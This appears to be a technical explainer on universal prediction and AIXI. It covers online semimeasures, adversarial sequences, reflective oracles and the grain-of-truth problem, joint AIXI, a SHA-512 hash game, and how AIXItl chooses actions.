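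An online semimeasure removes the remaining difficulty by assigning probabilities only to the labels. Adding an input xₙ to the record leaves its value unchanged, and adding a label divides that value between the possible labels:

P(x₁, b₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁, b₁, …, xₙ₋₁, bₙ₋₁)

P(x₁, b₁, …, xₙ) ≥ P(x₁, b₁, …, xₙ, 0) + P(x₁, b₁, …, xₙ, 1)

There is a universal online semimeasure, M_on, that dominates every other online semimeasure a program can approximate from below. If a k-bit program computes the labels, M_on gives the correct labels a probability of at least a constant times 2^(−k), regardless of the inputs or the number of labels. Because the inputs add nothing to the loss, this argument avoids the slack that weakened the one for M. The standard proof bounds the summed label error by k ln 2 plus a constant, without normalisation or a time limit.

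| What a k-bit program fixes | Predictor | Summed error on those bits | Order of the bound on squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every bit | M | at most k ln 2 + constant | k |
| Some of the bits | M_norm | can be infinite | k⁴ · 4ᵏ |
| The labels, within a time limit | M_norm | can be infinite | k³ (log k)⁴ |
| The labels | M_on | at most k ln 2 + constant | k |

### Rules that give only probabilities

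A rule may also leave some uncertainty, for example by making every tenth bit a 1 with probability 0.9. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether M_norm learns such rules when the other bits are unrestricted. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, think it probably does not.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, proved the result for a different predictor. A reflective oracle answers questions about the output probabilities of programs that can themselves consult the oracle, and it may answer at random when a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. A program of this kind can compute the predictions of a universal mixture over such programs. The mixture's class therefore includes the hybrid that was unavailable for M. This hybrid follows the rule where it applies and copies the mixture's predictions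 everywhere else.

When Kusum compares the mixture with this hybrid, the unrestricted bits cancel because both assign those bits the same probabilities. The expected sum of squared differences between the mixture's predictions and the rule's probabilities is at most ½(K + C) ln 2, where K is the complexity of the rule and C is a constant. For a 100-bit rule, this is about 35 plus a constant. For a rule that fixes bits with certainty, the same comparison bounds the unsquared sum of errors by (K + C) ln 2. The question remains open for ordinary M.

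*Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) defines an incomplete model as a set of probability measures, such as all those under which every second bit repeats the one before it. Kosoy's forecaster sets its probabilities like prices in a betting market, so that no gambler on a given list can make unlimited profits. If the true source satisfies one of the incomplete models the forecaster was built for, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1. This holds even if the data that the model leaves unrestricted depend on the forecasts. The method also handles partial rules about a single symbol, such as "the next number is odd".

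### What this means for AIXI

AIXI's mixture ξ treats actions the way M_on treats inputs, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov describe it as an application of online probability. If a k-bit program computes every percept from the history and the latest action, ξ's total error is at most k ln 2 plus a constant, however irregular the actions are.

Wyeth and Hutter examined what would happen if the mixture also had to predict the agent's actions. In their simplest environment, each percept repeats the action before it, so the actions take the place of the odd bits. ξ dominates this environment, but a joint mixture over actions and percepts does not, and for some sequences of actions the probability it assigns to the correct percepts tends to 0. Normalising the joint mixture restores convergence in every deterministic environment. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the failure occurs for worst-case actions,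 which an agent using the joint mixture might never choose.

ξ has to predict all of the observations, including the parts that have no structure. Suppose a screen shows a bit, the agent presses 0 or 1, and it receives a reward of 1 if the button matches the bit. If the bits have a computable distribution, the environment is in AIXI's class and the agent's estimate of its own reward converges as usual. Otherwise, the environment is outside the class, and predicting the reward becomes a problem of predicting selected bits in a sequence whose other bits have no computable distribution.

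Hutter asked in 2009 how well AIXI copes with complex but irrelevant inputs, which is a general form of this question. He expected noise with a computable distribution to do no harm. The theorems about selected bits concern M, so any conclusions about AIXI are inferences from them.

If an agent follows a fixed computable policy, its percepts determine its actions, so ξ becomes a semimeasure over percepts alone and equals M up to a constant factor. The theorem of Lattimore and colleagues then applies, and normalised ξ learns every computable pattern in the percepts that follow the agent's actual actions. This argument doesn't cover AIXI, because AIXI's policy is incomputable.

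The game does not obviously extend to AIXI either. When Alice puts weight on a long string, Bob sends more flow through every shorter string that leads to it. For an agent, each course of action has its own tree of percepts, and Alice could place a full unit of weight in every tree. Bob would have to choose the flow for early percepts without knowing which actions come later.

The usual definition of AIXI does not normalise ξ, and it counts probability assigned to the end of the percepts as zero reward. These two features probably have little effect on decisions in the screen example. If ξ gives 0.3 to a reward for the matching button and 0.001 to a reward for the other, the agent still presses the matching one. The probability that the percepts end could change this choice only if it differed enough between the two buttons, which is possible because a program may stop after one action and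 continue after another.

The slow decline of the errors matters little to an agent with a fixed horizon, because the chance that the pattern breaks within, say, the next 459 steps tends to 0 along with the errors. It could matter more to an agent whose horizon is always nine times its age. If the error at step n were 1/n, the probabilities that the pattern holds at each step within that horizon would multiply to only about 10%, whatever the agent's age. As with the sunrise, however, this product is not the forecast that AIXI would use to plan, because AIXI averages over future observations instead of taking them as given.

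## What happens when no program generates what it faces?

M's guarantees so far depend on some program accounting for all of the data, or at least for some of the bits. To see what can still be guaranteed without such a program, we first consider an adversary that chooses each bit to defeat one particular predictor.

### An adversary for every computable predictor

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this idea in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap, who hoped to turn inductive reasoning into a formal method. In Sterkenburg's short version of the argument, for any computable predictor there is a sequence in which the predictor gives each correct bit a probability of at most 1/2, so it never learns the sequence. This sequence is computable, because a program can run the predictor and print the bit to which it gives the lower probability. No computable predictor can therefore learn every computable sequence.

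Laplace's rule is a simple example. After n bits, it gives the next bit a probability of (number of ones + 1)/(n + 2) of being 1. Suppose the adversary always chooses the less likely bit, and chooses 1 when the two are equally likely. The first bit is then 1. The rule now gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the adversary chooses 0. The two bits are then equally likely again, so the third bit is 1. The probability of another 1 is now 3/5, so the fourth bit is 0. The sequence continues as 101010…, an obvious pattern that Laplace's rule never learns.

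A predictor that guesses each bit deterministically does even worse, since the adversary can make every guess wrong. Guessing at random helps, but the adversary can compute the probabilities by simulation and limit the predictor to about 50% accuracy.

### Strong predictors must be complex

*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) used the same construction to show that powerful computable predictors cannot be simple. In Legg's setting, a predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and it learns a sequence if it makes only finitely many mistakes on it.

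The program for the adversarial sequence consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions. If the predictor has k bits, the sequence has a program of at most k + c bits, where c is the same for every predictor. So a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits must have at least about n − c bits. Otherwise it would have to learn its own adversarial sequence, which it cannot do.

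This limit applies only to predictors that learn all such sequences. A tiny predictor that always outputs 0 still learns any sequence that starts with a million random bits and continues with zeros forever.

Legg also showed that a predictor of little more than n bits can learn to predict every sequence generated by a program of up to n bits. The predictor stores h, the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. To predict the next bit after k bits, it runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel until h of them have printed k + 1 bits. It then picks one whose first k bits match the data and predicts that program's next bit. Once k is large enough, only the h endless programs get that far, and the predictor stops making mistakes. For n = 1,000, storing h takes about 1,021 bits. No general method computes h, so the proof shows that the predictor exists but doesn't provide a way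 to write it.

For large n, it is impossible even to prove that a given predictor learns every sequence with a program of up to n bits. Suppose a formal system contained such a proof for some predictor p. A short program could then search through all proofs until it found such a proof, and print p. This program needs only the rules of the system and the number n, so its length grows like log n. But every program that prints p must have at least about n − c bits, which is a contradiction when n is large. Legg estimates that, for reasonable choices of formal system and universal machine, no such proofs exist once n is on the order of 1,000.

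These limits are less restrictive in practice than they may seem. Legg proved that the sequences only complex predictors can learn are extremely slow to compute. One small predictor learns every sequence whose n-th bit some program prints within 2ⁿ steps for all large n. After n bits of data, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps. A small predictor also exists for any other computable time limit. For sequences that someone could actually produce, the obstacle is therefore running time, not program length. The adversary of a fast predictor is also fast, so Legg's small predictor would learn its sequence. But after 100 bits of data, it would need up to about 6 · 10⁶⁰ steps for a single prediction.

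### The sequence that defeats M

Putnam's argument does not apply to M, because M is not computable. We can still define an adversarial sequence for it, in which the next bit is always the one to which M assigns the lower probability. No program prints this sequence, since M learns to predict every sequence that a program prints. Computing it would require a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program halts. A machine with this oracle could compute M to any desired accuracy, so it could find the less likely bit unless the two probabilities were nearly equal, in which case the choice would hardly matter.

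Anyone who always bet on the likelier bit under M would lose every bet on this sequence. M's probabilities are much less wrong than this suggests. Let aₜ again be M's probability for the correct bit at step t, which is now at most 1/2. A c-bit program that copies the rest of its input guarantees that

a₁ · a₂ · … · aₙ ≥ 2^(−c) · 2^(−n)

Each factor on the left is at most 1/2, so there is little room for any of them to be much smaller. Taking logarithms as before gives

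(1/2 − a₁) + (1/2 − a₂) + … ≤ ½ c ln 2 ≈ 0.35c

If the copying program is 20 bits long, the sum is at most 6.9, and M's probability for the correct bit falls below 0.4 at no more than 69 steps. M's predictions therefore converge to 1/2. M's value for the sequence's first n bits is at most 2^(−n), so no program shorter than n bits prints them. This means the sequence looks like coin flips, in the sense that it passes every computable test of randomness. The adversary of Laplace's rule did far more damage, because it produced 101010…, which a very short program predicts perfectly.

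A stronger version of M could sum over programs with access to a halting oracle. It would learn the sequence that defeats M, but a different sequence would defeat it. Sterkenburg points out that the same argument applies at every level of the resulting hierarchy.

| Predictor | Sequences it learns | What its adversary needs |
|---|---|---|
| A computable predictor | Some computable sequences | A computer |
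| M | Every computable sequence | A halting oracle |
| M over programs with a halting oracle | Every sequence computable with that oracle | A halting oracle for programs that use the first one |

M does not avoid this regress by belonging to the class of semimeasures that it sums over, because a program can approximate from below only M's values for whole strings, not its predictions. Sterkenburg proves this by contradiction. Suppose a program could approximate M's probability for the next bit from below. Another program could then print ones until the approximation showed that M's probability for another 1 was above 1/2, print a 0 instead, and start again. Each wait would end, because M's probability for another 1 approaches 1 during an unbroken run of ones. M would therefore give the wrong bit a probability above 1/2 infinitely often on a computable sequence, which is impossible.

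### What holds on every sequence

M's total logarithmic loss exceeds that of any k-bit computable predictor by at most k bits plus a constant. This bound needs no assumption about the source, so it still holds for adversarial sequences. For example, if a 500-bit predictor loses an average of 0.3 bits per step over a million steps, M loses an average of at most 0.3005, ignoring the constant. *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) concludes that M is at least as good as every computable mixture, up to such a constant, even when the environment is uncomputable.

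The bound does not cover every way of scoring predictions. On its own adversarial sequence, M's total loss is at most 20 bits higher than that of a predictor that always answers 1/2. But someone paid a dollar per correct guess would earn nothing by always guessing the bit M gives the higher probability, and about 50 cents per step by flipping a coin. M also fails to converge on some sequences where another predictor in its class converges. Sterkenburg notes that for any two versions of M, there are sequences on which their predictions never converge with each other.

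### A coin with an uncomputable bias

Noise can be uncomputable in a milder way. For example, a coin might land on 1 with probability θ, where the binary digits of θ are the halting sequence. No program can compute the coin's probabilities, so M's usual guarantee for noisy sources does not apply.

Leike notes that M does not merge strongly with such a coin, meaning that its probabilities do not become correct for all future events at once, however distant. If they did, then after some finite history M's probability for every future event would be within 0.1 of the coin's, including events about the share of ones in the next billion flips. A program that contained this history could approximate M from below until most of the probability was on shares close to a single value. Repeating this for longer runs of flips would compute θ to any number of digits, which is impossible because θ is uncomputable.

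M still predicts the flips almost as well as someone who knows θ. Its sum includes a coin for every rational bias, and some of these biases are very close to θ. After n flips, the data determine the bias only to within about 1/√n, so a fraction with about ½ log₂ n binary digits works nearly as well as θ itself. Consistent with Hutter's bound, M's expected loss exceeds that of a predictor who knows θ by about ½ log₂ n bits plus a constant. The logarithmic term is about 10 bits for a million flips and 20 for a trillion.

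The expected sum of squared errors over a million flips is then at most about 3.5, plus a constant. Leike calls this almost weak merging, meaning that M's probabilities for the next few flips are accurate except during a vanishing fraction of the time. Leike also reports that Daniil Ryabko showed that no predictor, including M, merges strongly with coins of every possible bias.

### Should we call M universal?

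Putnam's argument requires a universal method to learn every computable pattern and to be computable itself. M meets only the first requirement. Its defenders often reply that a program can approximate it, but Sterkenburg is skeptical. Anyone who wants an actual prediction has to stop the approximation at some point. If a program decides when to stop, the result is a computable predictor, which Putnam's adversary defeats, and if no program can decide, nobody can use the method.

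Sterkenburg adds that if we give up on computability, a plain mixture over all computable probability measures would be a more natural choice than M. It learns the same sources, and its probabilities sum to one, while those of a semimeasure can sum to less. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains M's success, because the convergence proofs require only that each explanation have some positive weight.

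Hutter considers M a "gold standard" for practical methods. Like Leike, he does not expect uncomputable environments to matter in practice, and even if they do, M still matches every computable mixture. He adds that rough approximations to M, such as data compressors, have worked well on many problems.

Sterkenburg answers that any computable predictor counts as an approximation to M for some choice of universal machine and computing limits, so the advice to approximate M doesn't rule out any computable predictor. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, describes a related conflict between two defenses of M. One is that the choice of machine matters little because different versions of M converge with enough data. The other is that incomputability matters little because computable approximations exist. The approximations do not always converge, so one cannot rely on both defenses.

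The two sides agree on the theorems. M keeps up with each computable predictor on every sequence, so it is a useful benchmark. But Putnam's and Legg's results show that no program can have M's ability to learn every computable sequence, and on this point Sterkenburg's objection seems right.

### When the environment contains another AIXI

Other agents are the most plausible source of uncomputable data for AIXI, because two AIXIs are each outside the other's class of environments.

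Adding AIXI to the class would not be enough. In matching pennies, two players choose a side of a coin at the same time. Player 1 wins if the sides match, and player 2 if they differ. Suppose both players know the rules, see each other's choices after every round, and use no randomness. If each player's class contained the other, both would eventually be almost certain of the other's next choice. Player 1 would then match player 2's choice and player 2 would choose the opposite of player 1's, which cannot both happen in the same round.

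AIXI may not detect that its model of the environment is wrong. Suppose it plays matching pennies as player 1, without knowing the rules, against an opponent with an oracle that lets it predict each of AIXI's choices and play the opposite. AIXI then loses every round, whereas a player that chose at random would win half the time. AIXI's history is identical to one from an environment in which the other coin always shows the opposite of AIXI's choice. A very short program generates that environment, because it can read AIXI's choice from its input tape. AIXI therefore comes to predict the other coin correctly, and correctly estimates that its policy will earn nothing. But it also comes to expect nothing from the side it didn't choose, which would have won every round.

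### The grain of truth problem

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that the play of agents in an infinitely repeated game converges to an approximate Nash equilibrium if they know the game, give some positive prior weight to each other's actual policies, and act optimally given their beliefs. In such an equilibrium, no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only its own policy. The positive prior weight is called a "grain of truth". It is hard to find a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

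*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players cooperate or defect. Defecting always brings a player more in that round, but both do better if both cooperate. One class contains the policies that cooperate until a fixed step, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth. Adding tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, breaks this property. The class of all computable policies has a similar problem, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers.

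### How a reflective oracle helps

Leike and colleagues solved the problem with a reflective oracle, the device that Kusum later used for rules that give only probabilities. Each question to it concerns a program T that may itself consult the oracle, an input x and a number p: does T output 1 on input x with a probability above p? The oracle must follow two rules:

- If T outputs 1 with a probability above p, the answer is yes.
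- If T outputs 0 with a probability above 1 − p, the answer is no.

In all other cases the oracle may give either answer, or choose at random.

A program can ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. The oracle can't always give the same answer, because the program would always output 0 after a yes and 1 after a no, making the answer wrong. The only consistent solution is for the oracle to answer yes half the time. The program then outputs 1 with a probability of exactly 1/2, so the oracle is bound neither by the rule that requires a yes above 1/2 nor by the rule that requires a no below it. Similarly, the only equilibrium in matching pennies is for both players to choose heads or tails with equal probability.

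The new class contains every environment that a program with the oracle can compute. If a program sometimes fails to answer, the oracle assigns the missing probability to the possible outputs. A program with the oracle can also compute the mixture over this class, so the class contains the mixture.

It remains to show that an agent can find its best action without leaving the class. Suppose it has to choose between α and β, whose values under the mixture are V(α) and V(β). A program with the oracle can output 1 with probability

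(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2

and the agent asks the oracle whether this is above 1/2. With V(α) = 0.7 and V(β) = 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle must say yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the oracle may answer at random, but then both actions are optimal. The Bayes-optimal policy is therefore in the class, and every such agent gives positive weight to environments that contain other agents like itself.

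Leike and colleagues also proved that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that converge to its answers, though without showing how close they are. The program works through a list of all possible questions. At stage k, it rounds the answer probabilities for the first k questions to multiples of 2^(−k) and tests them by running each program for k steps. It then adds another question, and returns to an earlier stage if no option passes the test. Each stage has finitely many options, so every answer probability eventually converges. Because some answers are random, a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle.

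### Agents that do not know the game

A grain of truth does not guarantee that players reach an equilibrium if they also have to learn which game they are playing. Leike and colleagues give an example with matching pennies. Player 1 repeats the sequence α, α, β forever, and player 2 always plays α, so player 1 wins two rounds in three. Player 2 could win every round by repeating β, β, α. But each player's prior assigns a high probability to never receiving reward again if it departs from its current policy. Both players are Bayes-optimal and correctly predict their own rewards, but they never reach an equilibrium.

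The remedy is an agent that explores enough, such as one that uses Thompson sampling. Such an agent picks an environment at random according to its current weights and follows the best policy for that environment for a while. For each agent, the game and the other players together form a single environment in the class, so an agent whose value approaches the best attainable value in every such environment also approaches a best response to the others. Leike and colleagues proved that if all agents use Thompson sampling over this class, then in any computable game, and for every ε above 0, the probability that each agent is within ε of a best response tends to 1. These policies are limit-computable.

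The agents do not learn about situations that never arise, so they may still respond badly in them. The equilibrium may also be bad for every agent. Constant defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and Leike notes that agents using Thompson sampling need not learn to cooperate.

*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) extends this work by proving a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which Bayesian players know the game. The 2016 paper concentrated on unknown games and Thompson sampling, and did not fully state or prove this solution. Wyeth and colleagues find it surprising that equilibria with random choices emerge even though nothing requires Bayesian players to randomise. They also generalised reflective oracles from bits to larger sets of symbols, and answered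 a question from Catt and colleagues by constructing an agent that predicts its own actions and has consistent beliefs about its own policy.

### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) go further by making the agent part of the world it models. Their agents consider whole universes that generate both the percepts and the agent's own actions, rather than environments that take actions as input. The agents start from a Solomonoff prior over a class that includes every computable universe, and reflective oracles again provide the grain of truth.

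A universe containing two agents with unrelated 1,000-bit programs takes about 2,000 bits to describe. If both agents run the same program, it takes little more than 1,000 bits, so the prior gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble each other. An agent's own choice can then be evidence about what others will do. Meulemans and colleagues prove that this prior always creates some dependence between the agent's policy and its environment.

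This can change the best action in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players receive 0.6 if they cooperate and 0.2 if they defect, while a player who defects alone receives 1 and leaves the other with 0. If an agent treats the other player's choice as independent of its own, defecting is better whatever the other does. If it instead believes that the other player will make the same choice with probability s, cooperating is worth 0.6s and defecting is worth 0.2s + (1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Against an exact copy, s is 1, so cooperating is worth 0.6 and defecting is worth 0.2.

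Decision theorists have long disagreed about whether this reasoning is rational. Causal decision theorists judge an action only by its effects, so they recommend defecting even against a copy, since one player's choice does not cause the other's. Meulemans and colleagues side with evidential decision theory, which also counts what an action indicates about the world. They prove that their agents converge to an approximate "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is nearly a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are. Two such agents could therefore settle on defection if neither believes strongly enough that the other will make the same choice.

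## How does AIXI play a game whose observations are hash values?

A short program can produce observations that look like noise to anyone with a real computer. The forum post *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* describes such a game. In each round, the agent sees a random-looking 512-bit string h and presses one of two buttons, 0 or 1. Whichever button it presses, it then sees a 256-bit string s for which SHA512(s) = h. If it pressed 1, it also receives a dollar.

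The best way to earn money is to press 1 every time and ignore both strings. The post mainly aims to show that AIXItl can fail to do this, but it first considers AIXI and predicts that AIXI will press 1 in most rounds. This is probably right for a reasonable choice of universal machine, although one of the reasons the post gives for expecting exceptions is mistaken.

### What a hash function does

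A hash function turns a string of any length into a string of fixed length. Websites use hash functions to check passwords, storing only the hash of each password and comparing hashes when someone logs in. The US National Security Agency designed SHA-512, which dates from 2001 and produces 512 bits. It mixes the input with a list of constants in 80 rounds of simple operations on 64-bit words. Changing a single bit of the input changes about half of the output bits.

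Computing a hash takes a tiny fraction of a second, but no published method recovers a random 256-bit input from its SHA-512 hash much faster than trying inputs one by one.

There are 2²⁵⁶ possible values of s but 2⁵¹² strings of 512 bits, so at most one such string in 2²⁵⁶ is the hash of some s. A string of 512 coin flips would almost never be the hash of any s.

### How many bits the hash relation saves

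Assume that each s consists of 256 fresh coin flips. A program that copies h and s from its input reads 512 bits for h and 256 for s, or 768 bits a round. A program that contains SHA-512 can read only the 256 bits of s, compute h from them, and print h first, which saves 512 bits a round.

The hash program is longer to begin with. If the extra length is 10,000 bits, it breaks even after 10,000/512 ≈ 19.5 rounds.

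| Point in the game | Bits saved so far | Weight of the hash program relative to the copying program |
|---|---|---|
| After round 10 | 5,120 | 2^(−4880) |
| After round 19 | 9,728 | 2^(−272) |
| In round 20, after h | 9,984 | 2^(−16) |
| In round 20, after s | 10,240 | 2^240 |

Each string contributes half of the saving. The copying program assigns any particular h a probability of 2^(−512), while the hash program assigns 2^(−256) to an h that has a matching s. Once h is known, the hash program predicts s with certainty, and the copying program assigns it a probability of 2^(−256).

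The figure of 10,000 bits is an assumption. The 80 constants alone would take 5,120 bits if the program listed them, but a short routine can compute them from the cube roots of the first 80 primes. If the extra length were 20,000 bits, the hash program would take the lead in round 40.

### Knowing s in advance

From round 21 on, AIXI effectively knows s as soon as it sees h. Its sum includes the hash program with every possible s as input, and only inputs that produce the observed h keep their weight. This amounts to trying all 2²⁵⁶ candidates. Each wrong candidate has a chance of about 2^(−512) of producing the same h, so the expected number of wrong matches is

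2²⁵⁶ · 2^(−512) = 2^(−256)

or about 10^(−77). AIXI would not even need all of h. After its first 266 bits, the expected number of wrong candidates is already down to 2^(−10), so AIXI could predict most of the remaining 246 bits too.

Hutter makes a similar point about RSA, a widely used encryption method. Its public key is the product of two large primes, and anyone who knows the primes can decrypt the messages. Finding them may take an extremely long time, but a program that searches for them is short. AIXI's formula does not depend on running time, so AIXI has very little to learn.

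Knowing s doesn't help a player earn more in the hash game, because the pay depends only on the button pressed. It would help in a variant that paid a dollar for pressing the button that matches the first bit of s. After about 20 rounds of that variant, AIXI would win every time, while a player who could not invert SHA-512 would win about half the rounds.

The search confirms that the current round follows the same rule as the earlier ones. An alternative explanation is that h was a hash in every round before round n but is random now. This explanation takes about K(n) more bits to describe, and a random h would have a match with a probability of only about 2^(−256). AIXI finds the match before it presses a button, so it gives this explanation almost no weight. AIXItl may be unable to rule it out, and the post's argument against AIXItl starts from that possibility.

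### Learning which button pays

The rule for the reward is much simpler than SHA-512. One explanation is that the reward always equals the number on the button. Another is that this holds until round n, after which pressing 0 is rewarded instead. The second explanation takes about K(n) more bits because it has to specify n.

Hutter gives an upper limit for this cost:

K(n) ≤ log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n + constant

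Without the constant, this is 16.6 bits for n = 1,000. A change in exactly round 1,000 therefore has about 1/100,000 of the weight of "1 pays". If we treat the formula as exact, after 1,000 paid rounds all possible changes before round 1,000,000 have a combined probability of about 3%.

After 1,000 presses have paid 1,000 dollars, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 1,001/1,000,001, or about 0.1%, that 1 will pay in every round up to the millionth. This is far lower than the probability under ξ, because ξ gives the simple rule "1 always pays" a positive weight from the start, while Laplace's rule gives it zero weight.

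AIXI also doesn't have to guess when a change might come. If pressing 1 stops paying, AIXI finds out the next time it presses 1, at a cost of one dollar.

### What a press of 0 is worth

While the agent presses only 1, the explanations "pressing 0 pays nothing" and "pressing 0 pays two dollars" predict the same percepts, so their relative weights never change. If one explanation is 10 bits longer than the other, it still has 1/1,024 of the other's weight after a million rounds.

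Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how we convert dollars into rewards between 0 and 1. If a dollar is a reward of 1, no button can pay more than a dollar, so an agent that is sure button 1 pays a dollar gains nothing by trying button 0. If a dollar is a reward of 1/2, a button could pay two dollars.

In that case, let q be the probability that 0 pays two dollars in every round, and assume that it otherwise pays nothing. With n rounds left, all counted equally, pressing 1 throughout brings n dollars. Trying 0 once and then staying with the better button brings, on average,

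q · 2n + (1 − q)(n − 1) = n + q(n + 1) − 1

dollars. The test is therefore worthwhile when q(n + 1) is above 1. For q = 1/1,024, this takes at least 1,024 more rounds. With 1,000 rounds left the test loses about two cents on average, and with 10,000 left it gains $8.77.

In the actual game, the test costs a dollar and shows that 0 paid nothing this time. It doesn't rule out explanations in which 0 starts paying later, or only on the second press. AIXI may judge these too unlikely to test, and Orseau proved that in some computable environments this kind of caution keeps it from ever reaching the best attainable reward.

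### Can we prove that AIXI mostly presses 1?

The post gives no proof, but on-policy convergence provides a partial one. Let a dollar be a reward of 1. By definition, AIXI expects at least as much reward from its own policy as from always pressing 1. Its estimate of its own future reward also becomes accurate as the history grows. So if its estimate for always pressing 1 approaches the maximum of 1, its actual future reward must approach 1 as well. The discount-weighted share of future rounds in which it presses 0 must then approach zero.

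The estimate for always pressing 1 approaches 1 if the agent has pressed nothing else, because on-policy convergence applies to that policy too. But there is no guarantee for every universal machine. Leike and Hutter showed that for any computable policy, some universal prior makes AIXI follow it as long as AIXI expects more than a small chosen amount of reward from it.

A policy that presses 1 in even rounds and 0 in odd rounds earns half of the available dollars. The prior can give a high weight to an environment where any departure from this pattern ends all future reward. AIXI then keeps alternating, so it never sees evidence against that environment. Any proof that AIXI mostly presses 1 therefore has to assume something about the universal machine.

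### Does AIXI prefer regular sequences of presses?

The post gives two reasons why AIXI would not press 1 every time. The first, exploration, is sound. The second is that the prior supposedly gives the agent an incentive to minimize the Kolmogorov complexity of its own actions.

Standard AIXI has no such incentive, because its programs receive the actions as input. Hutter calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof that ξ converges. The hash program needs 256 bits a round whether the presses are all 1, alternate between 0 and 1, or follow coin flips.

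A preference for compressible actions, if AIXI had one, would discourage it from exploring by pressing 0. An unbroken run of 1s is among the most compressible sequences, and a single exploratory 0 in round n would add about K(n) bits to its description.

### A version of AIXI that predicts its own actions

The post's remark comes closer to describing a different agent, whose mixture covers actions as well as percepts. Hutter listed this agent as a possible alternative to AIXI in 2003. Wyeth and Hutter analyzed it in 2025 under the name joint AIXI, as the most direct way to make AIXI treat its own actions as part of the world. Other researchers had usually assumed that joint AIXI would fail, but had not proved it.

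Joint AIXI applies M to the whole record of actions and percepts. Each hypothesis ν therefore assigns probabilities to the agent's presses too. When the agent considers an action a, the weight of ν becomes

w(ν | past, a) = w(ν) · ν(past, a) / M(past, a)

Joint AIXI treats its own action as evidence about which hypothesis is true, so the action changes the hypotheses' weights before any percept arrives. It still chooses the action with the highest expected reward, so compressible presses have no value to it in themselves.

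For example, suppose that two hypotheses remain, and that both predict a dollar for pressing 1.

| Hypothesis | Current weight | Probability that the agent presses 0 | Pay for 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.01 | nothing |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.5 | two dollars |

With one round left and these weights, standard AIXI calculates an expected reward of 0.1 · $2 = $0.20 for pressing 0, so it presses 1. Joint AIXI first updates the weights on the press itself. For a press of 0, the weight of X becomes proportional to 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009 and that of Y to 0.1 · 0.5 = 0.05, which raises Y's share to 85%. The expected reward for pressing 0 is then $1.69, so the agent presses 0 and receives nothing if X is true. Wyeth and Hutter describe this method as a kind of evidential decision theory.

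The effect requires a prior that links the agent's presses to their rewards. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if each hypothesis combines a policy with an environment, and its prior weight is the product of a weight for each, the joint mixture predicts percepts exactly as the ordinary mixture does. With such a prior, pressing 0 would be evidence about the agent's policy but not about the reward for pressing 0.

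In the hash game, the reward equals the button pressed. Wyeth and Hutter showed that under this reward rule, the joint mixture can fail on some uncomputable sequences of presses. If the agent follows a computable policy, such as pressing 1 in every round, the entire record has a computable distribution and the usual error bounds apply.

Normalising the joint mixture prevents this failure. A program can compute each s from h by exhaustive search, so the theorem of Lattimore and colleagues implies that the normalised mixture also learns to predict s, even if no program generates the strings s.

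Good predictions still don't guarantee good play, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* proposes a compromise in which the agent has a joint model of actions and observations but updates its weights only on observations. In the example with X and Y, this agent would keep the weights at 0.9 and 0.1 while considering 0, and would press 1. Wyeth and Hutter describe a similar mixture and show that it dominates both the ordinary mixture and the joint one up to a constant factor.

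## What can an agent with limited computation learn about data it cannot decode?

In the hash game, AIXI finds s from h by trying all 2²⁵⁶ candidates, which no real computer could do. An agent with limited computation has to press a button without knowing s and without being certain that any s matches h.

Approximating AIXI more closely doesn't solve this problem. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) proves that a program can approximate a policy whose value under ξ is within any chosen ε of the best. The program's answers eventually stop changing, but nothing shows when they have. An agent that has to act on time needs a fixed limit on computation, and Hutter designed AIXItl for this case.

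### How AIXItl chooses an action

One way to limit AIXI's computation is to keep its formula but ignore every environment whose program is longer than l bits or takes more than t steps. Hutter considers this useless in practice, because the agent would still have to search every course of action up to its horizon. In chess, it would be guaranteed to match only players that search every line of play within time t, which are very weak.

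AIXItl searches through complete agents instead. Each candidate is a program that reads the history and outputs an action together with a number w, its estimate of the reward it will collect from then on. Hutter calls a program a valid approximation if, after every possible history, w is no higher than the program's true expected reward under ξ. AIXItl then works as follows:

1. Write down every string of l_P bits and check which ones prove, in a fixed formal system, that some program is valid. Keep those programs.
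2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. Run each remaining program on the history for up to t steps. If it doesn't finish, set its w to 0.
4. Take the action of the program with the highest w.
5. Add the new percept to the history and return to step 3.

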